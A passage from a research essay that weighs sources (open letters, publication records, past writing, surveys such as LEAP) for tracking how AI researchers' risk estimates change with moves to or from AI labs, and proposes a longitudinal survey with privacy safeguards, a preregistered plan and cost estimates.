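Some LEAP questions would not suit this purpose. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a correction to one result. The institute's report had presented 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the average expert had predicted that 23% of panel members would say such a scenario best matched the state of AI. A researcher who joins a lab could change their answer to that question because they now think differently about the other panel members.

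### Signatures, papers and old essays

An investigator can get names, employers and dates from open letters without running a survey. The Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, had hundreds of signatories from universities and companies. Among those who were then at universities, a study could compare the share who signed the July 2026 letter on slowing AI between people who later joined AI labs and people who didn't. If the true signing rates were 30% and 50%, the study would need about 91 people in each group.

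A missing signature is hard to interpret, though, because the person may have disagreed, disliked one sentence, feared a manager or never seen the letter. Someone can also rank extinction risk alongside pandemics, as one text does, and still oppose the slowdown that the other calls for. And a broad statement leaves little room for views to change. When Kestin and Soares polled their audience using the 2023 wording, 93% agreed with it before Soares spoke.

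Publication records are the best source on the moves themselves. Jurowetzki and colleagues assigned each researcher to the institution that appeared on most of their papers each year. They paired everyone who moved to industry with a similar researcher who stayed in academia, and gave the stayer an imaginary moving date after the same number of years. They then compared the pair's citations using a difference-in-differences analysis. The movers' influence rose at first but declined the longer they spent in industry, so a study that stopped after a year would have missed the decline. Risk estimates might also change again after the first year at a lab.

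The pairing method would work without changes for risk estimates, but the publication database doesn't contain them, and it doesn't record grants or shares either. It dates moves only to the year, and a paper can come out long after its author has changed jobs. Someone who joins a lab and stops publishing may never appear as a mover, which is a growing problem as the labs publish less.

Old essays, talks and posts could fill in the missing opinions if software can score them reliably, but the evidence that it can is mixed. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) had 3,718 written answers about the one thing that most worries AI researchers. They tried topic-modelling software, which groups texts by their vocabulary, but found it unhelpful and coded the answers by hand. One researcher's first attempt on a tenth of the answers produced 65 categories,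 which the team later reduced to 51. Company researchers named hype more often than university researchers did (7% against 4%), but the survey ran only once, in summer 2024, so it can't show whether the employer caused the difference.

Only 3% named existential risk as their main worry. Someone who puts extinction at 10% could still answer "misinformation". Software that counts topics would therefore measure what people find pressing or feel free to discuss, rather than how likely they think a catastrophe is. Press reports are worse sources than the original statements. The summary line of Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, replaces the 4% and 15% in Christiano's own statement with "meaningful risk".

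Language models can follow an argument much better than topic-modelling software can. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* used Claude to extract the main objections from 42 interviews with AI experts. But when a model scores texts from before and after a career move or funding change, it may recognise the author. For example, it might overstate the alarm in an anonymous passage Hinton wrote in 2022 because he later resigned to warn people about AI. Removing names won't prevent this for famous texts. An investigator could test for this bias by having people who don't know who the author is score a random sample, and by checking whether the model's errors run in one direction for people who left labs. Using models from several companies would also be sensible, since the researchers under study may work for the company that made the model.

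| Source | Follows individuals? | Employer known? | Dates | Measures risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes, 49 people | In 2016; a later move would need checking | 2016 and 2019 | Yes, but pooled with new respondents |
| AI Impacts surveys | Only if it contacts people again | Industry or academia | Four rounds, 2016–2024 | Yes |
| LEAP | Yes | Would need matching to each member's career | Monthly waves | Yes, but not necessarily every month |
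| Open letters | By name | As the signatory gives it | Date of the letter | Yes or no, to one text |
| Publication records | Yes | From papers | Year only | No |
| Past writing | By name | From a CV or profile | Day of publication | Only if the author raised it |

### A study that could work

None of these sources covers everything, but most of the missing data would be cheap to collect if someone started before the moves happen. A university group without money from AI companies or from donors worried about AI could recruit about 1,000 researchers at universities, nonprofits and labs. The group's funding would matter because critics already ask whether AI Impacts shades its results to please donors. AI Impacts replies that money for such surveys is easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents. The group should recruit heavily among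 people finishing their doctorates, because Jurowetzki and colleagues found that moves to industry tend to come early in a career.

Everyone would get the same few questions in the same words every time:

- How likely is it that AI kills at least 10% of the world's population by the end of 2040?
- How likely is it that people permanently lose control of their future to AI by then?
- What would both answers be if superintelligence existed by 2030?
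- How likely is each of the main labs to publish, within a year, the safety tests it has promised?

Researchers would first give their own impression and then a figure that allows for other people's views, since the two can differ as much as Hinton's do. Answers to the last question can be checked within a year and would show whether people become more generous to the lab they are about to join than to its rivals, as credit analysts did with their future employers.

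To keep answers private, the investigators would store names separately from answers, share no answers with employers, and publish averages only for groups large enough to hide individuals. This would remove much of the speech filter, but not all of it, because some participants wouldn't trust the promise of privacy.

Every three months, participants would answer the survey and report their employer, grants and rough shareholdings, as well as whether they had applied for a job at a lab or were thinking of leaving one. These reports would include application dates and rejections, which outsiders rarely learn about. Anyone who reported an application or a plan to leave would switch to monthly questions. An equal number of randomly chosen colleagues would switch too, so that the movers' answers wouldn't differ just because they were questioned more often.

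The investigators should publish their analysis plan before the first answers come in. Otherwise they could try several definitions and report only the one that gave the result they wanted. The plan would specify who counts as a mover, which answer is the baseline, how to treat an estimate of 0%, and that the main test is in log-odds, with percentage points alongside. The investigators could still improve the method later. Zhang and colleagues registered a plan, then found a better way to combine forecasts, disclosed the switch, and also reported the results from the original method.

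If 3% of the 1,000 join a frontier lab each year and 60% of those answer both before and after, the study would gain 18 usable cases a year and reach 38 in a little over two years. The test is cleanest for people who come straight from universities, and if only half of the joiners did, reaching 38 such cases would take more than four years. Leavers would accumulate more slowly. If 200 participants worked at labs and 10% of them left each year, the same response rate would give 12 cases a year, and reaching 38 would take just over three years. At $50 per participant per round, the amount AI Impacts has paid respondents, four rounds a year would cost about $200,000, plus staff and the extra monthly questions.

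A lab could still forbid its employees to take part, or new employees could decide that answering isn't worth the trouble. If new employees stopped answering in the month they started work and other participants didn't, the investigators would at least know who had stopped, when, and what they had thought just before.
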